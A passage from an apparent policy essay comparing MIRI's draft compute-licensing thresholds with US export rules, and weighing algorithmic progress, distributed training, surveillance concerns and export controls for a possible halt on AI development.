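| Rule or plan | What the threshold triggers | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Registration, inspection and control of use | 253,184 | 16 |
| November 2026 export rule | A license to supply computing power to a Chinese company | 12 million | 760 |
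| AI Diffusion Rule, small-order exemption | A license for larger foreign orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Executive Order 14110, also cited in the Pause Button paper | A report to the government | 800 million to 1.6 billion | 50,500 to 101,000 |

The last row gives a range because the executive order did not specify a bit length. MIRI's threshold is about 47 times lower than the one in the November 2026 export rule, and more than 3,000 times lower than the one in the executive order. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach MIRI's threshold, so an owner could have at most four B300s without registering them.

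The next table shows how long 16 or 760 H100s would take to reach various training thresholds, assuming 8-bit numbers and half the chips' top speed, as Scher and colleagues do.

| Threshold for one training run | Operations | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, approval needed | 10²² | 7.3 days | 4 hours |
| MIRI draft, ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 73 days | 1.5 days |
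| MIRI draft, ban on new models | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 15 days |
| Example in the Pause Button paper | 10²⁵ | 20 years | 5 months |
| Executive Order 14110 and AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | 200 years | 4 years |

US law lets a Chinese company rent just under 760 H100s without a license, and with those it could pass MIRI's limit for new models in about two weeks. BIS can accept this because the company would still be far behind the leading American developers, but under a halt the limit would apply no matter who is ahead.

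The table also shows a gap in MIRI's draft. The owner of sixteen H100s would not have to register them. The chips are too slow to be much use for training a new model above the limit, but they could exceed the limit for modifying an older one in about ten weeks. Many developers have published their models' weights, so this kind of violation would be among the easiest to hide.

### What a license would add to export law

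Export law lets a Texas company that already has 10,000 H100s use them as it likes. Under MIRI's draft, officials would register the chips on the first day, and the company would need approval to move them even across the street. The threshold for needing inspectors' approval to train would be 10²² operations, which the chips could perform in about 17 minutes, so almost any serious training run would need approval. After about 28 hours, a run would reach the level at which training becomes illegal.

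The license would therefore apply to American owners, to chips bought years earlier, and to possession and training as well as transfer. Export law covers possession and use abroad only when the chips are sold or their use changes, but a domestic license would apply even if neither happened.

The purpose would also be different. Officials who want to preserve a lead can raise their thresholds as the leading companies grow, as BIS planned to do under the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials enforcing a halt would have to lower their thresholds as training methods improved, just to keep the halt equally strict. The licensing office would have to keep lowering its thresholds while the companies it regulated grew richer and had more to gain from changing the law.

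*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* accepts that hardware is the most practical thing to restrict, but objects to licensing because a licensing office can favor established companies over startups, while a fixed limit on operations applies equally to every company. MIRI's ban above 10²⁴ operations is such a limit. Below it, inspectors have to judge each run, and a large company with a compliance department would probably find this easier than a university lab.

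Writing about Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that an alarmed president could impose such a system quickly. Private companies own the chips, and Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. Friedman adds that even a frightened government can't count on being competent at a new task, because the ability to do one task may not carry over to another. BIS's unfinished inspections support this view.

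### Why ControlAI opposes a domestic data center ban

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan *A Narrow Path*, wants an international ban on superintelligence but opposes halting data center construction in the United States alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour expect companies to respond to a construction ban by improving their algorithms, using existing data centers, or building abroad. China could also keep going. In their view, the ban would weaken the American economy and military without preventing superintelligence.

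To show how much algorithms matter, they cite the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 to $73 over about seven years. The cost fell by a factof nearly 600 overall, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Part of the drop came from cheaper computing, so the figure overstates the contribution of algorithms.

A well-designed license could address some of these objections. It could cover existing data centers, which Senator Sanders' proposed moratorium would leave running. It could also come with limits on chip exports, as in his bill, to make moving abroad harder. But a US law can't stop a Chinese company from training on Chinese chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese developer would catch up in about six months.

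ControlAI prefers an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. It proposes enforcing the agreement with export controls, tariffs and sanctions, and argues that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence.

The argument against acting alone applies much more strongly to a limit on compute than to a register of chips. A company that reports its chips to the government can still use them as before, so China gains little from the American rule. Congress could therefore create the register first and make the training limits depend on an agreement. The register would also support a national ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI favors, because officials enforcing the ban would need to know which training runs to examine.

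### Falling compute needs

Any compute threshold weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the number needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *r*, then after *t* years a developer can match a model that once took 10²⁴ operations with:

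operations needed = 10²⁴ ÷ rᵗ

At a factor of 3, this falls to 10²² in just over four years. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, could then do the work in about a week. At a factor of 60, after one year they could do it in 12 days.

Officials could respond by lowering the cluster threshold. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, it would fall from 16 H100s to about 5, then to about 2, and then below one H100 in the third year. By then every owner of an AI chip would need a license, and a few years later the rule might cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

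They propose to slow the decline by restricting research. Their draft would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. It would still allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work, so governments could interview many of them and track their jobs.

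The limits on research may be the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips, but a few researchers working on an idea leave much less evidence. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

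Plan A instead requires companies to publish their algorithms, so that no single company or government can get far ahead. Publication may help prevent a concentration of power, but it also spreads the knowledge that would let a hidden project manage with fewer chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel could run a broad set of tests on new models and lower the threshold whenever a developer reached a known level of performance with less compute. This would keep the rule up to date, but officials would still have to find the smaller clusters the lower threshold newly covered.

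### Training across many sites

Developers could also split a large training run among many small sites. An H100 cluster just small enough to avoid registration under MIRI's draft needs two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If 24 such clusters could be combined with no loss of efficiency, they would need about a month. Their 384 H100s would be worth about $12 million at 2025 prices.

MIRI's draft makes this illegal because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. Such clusters would be hard to find. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise it, or that intelligence agencies could search for the people involved.

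The draft's memory limit would help restrict the simplest methods of distributed training, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could hold a model with about 80 billion weights. That is large enough to be useful but much smaller than the leading models. Splitting a bigger model between sites would require far more communication.

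*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes slowing the connections that leave registered sites. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly but allow data in and out of the group only very slowly. The outside connection would be fast enough to deliver text to users, but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, although inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added another cable.

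Alexander notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. That is reassuring for a plan that would restrict only the largest runs. But if a leading model takes about 10²⁷ operations, the decentralized run took about 10²⁴, which is the threshold where MIRI's ban begins.

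### How governments could lose their leverage

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They include the spread of untracked chips, growing public dependence on AI, and a war between the United States and China. He classifies most as at least difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are better training methods and entirely new approaches to AI. The other three involve dangerous models that already exist.

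Compute licensing mainly controls the training of models, which is much easier to control than their use. A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a customer can run a copy on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they would fit in the memory of a cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered. If a developer trained a dangerous model and promised to delete it, inspectors could not reliably confirm that no copies remained.

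MIRI's draft lets companies run existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to help develop superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. If a model can now do much of the work of an AI researcher, a halt on training would leave an important route to superintelligence open. Officials would then have to monitor how people use such models, and small clusters would matter much more.

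Barnett recommends acting early because nobody will know when it is too late. Governments could track existing chips, keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps cost much less than a halt. Renting would keep the chips in large data centers that inspectors could find later. The November 2026 export rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips. If those companies turn to smuggled chips instead, the rule may work against a future halt.

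### Does licensing chips mean surveillance?

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules would require chip factories, data centers and large customers to register and accept inspections. He compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people barely notice the controls. He guesses that Plan A would make chips one of the most heavily regulated industries and raise prices by a few percent.

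Plan A would mostly leave ordinary computers alone for now. It estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. But if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double from its current level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, Plan A would limit production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. People could legitimately object that the redesign lets someone else decide what their own computers may do, even if nobody monitors how they use them.

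Alexander also argues that the Trump administration quietly adopted comparable rules in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling H200s to China. Those conditions show that officials can write such rules and that sellers will accept them to reach a foreign market. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because American companies have not had to accept such rules for chips they use at home.

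He concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom, because companies could no longer train new models with openly published weights after 2030. He also worries that a government might adopt that ban without the measures meant to spread power among more companies and countries.

The surveillance charge is more serious against MIRI's draft, under which officials would monitor people as well as chips by interviewing researchers, following their employment and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to accept some risk of abuse if superintelligence is close and the halt would work. It is much less persuasive to someone who doubts either point, and it leaves open how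 to keep an office that tracks researchers from expanding its role. To prevent that, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by more than one country.

### Do export controls help or hurt?

Supporters of a halt disagree about whether US export controls bring an agreement closer. Scher and Thiergart think the controls help because they keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must cooperate. They add that the United States might be able to control the most advanced AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through strong export controls and kept its models' weights secure. The best Chinese model is now about three months behind, so the United States does not currently meet that condition.

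Enforcing the controls also gives officials practice at tasks that a halt would require, such as tracing chips through resellers and checking where they are. Barnett recommends stronger enforcement for this reason and because inspectors would later have to find every smuggled chip.

The opposing argument is that the controls deepen the rivalry that an agreement would have to overcome. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to the idea of governing AI through compute, and describes a competition that many American policymakers regard as winner-take-all. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that China is unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position in AI, and that such controls reduce a country's incentive to follow international norms because it already suffers part of the penalty for being an outcast. This is only one person's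 reasoning, but Beijing reacted to American proposals for tracking chips by summoning Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors. Chinese officials may see any inspection technology from the United States the same way.

Some American critics distrust an agreement for the opposite reason. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US defense think tank, argues that China is behind in important areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it catches up. It also considers arms control a poor model because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that inspectors can count. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by counting chips and operations instead of AI systems. The fear that China would cheat is harder to address, and is why the draft puts each country's inspectors in the other's data centers.

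Export controls could also give Washington something to offer. Under MIRI's draft, only countries that join can buy AI chips, so membership is worth more if chips are otherwise hard to get. Lifting the controls could be part of China's reward for signing. But Beijing already limits imports of American chips, which makes the offer less attractive, and it will probably lose more of its value as Huawei's output grows.
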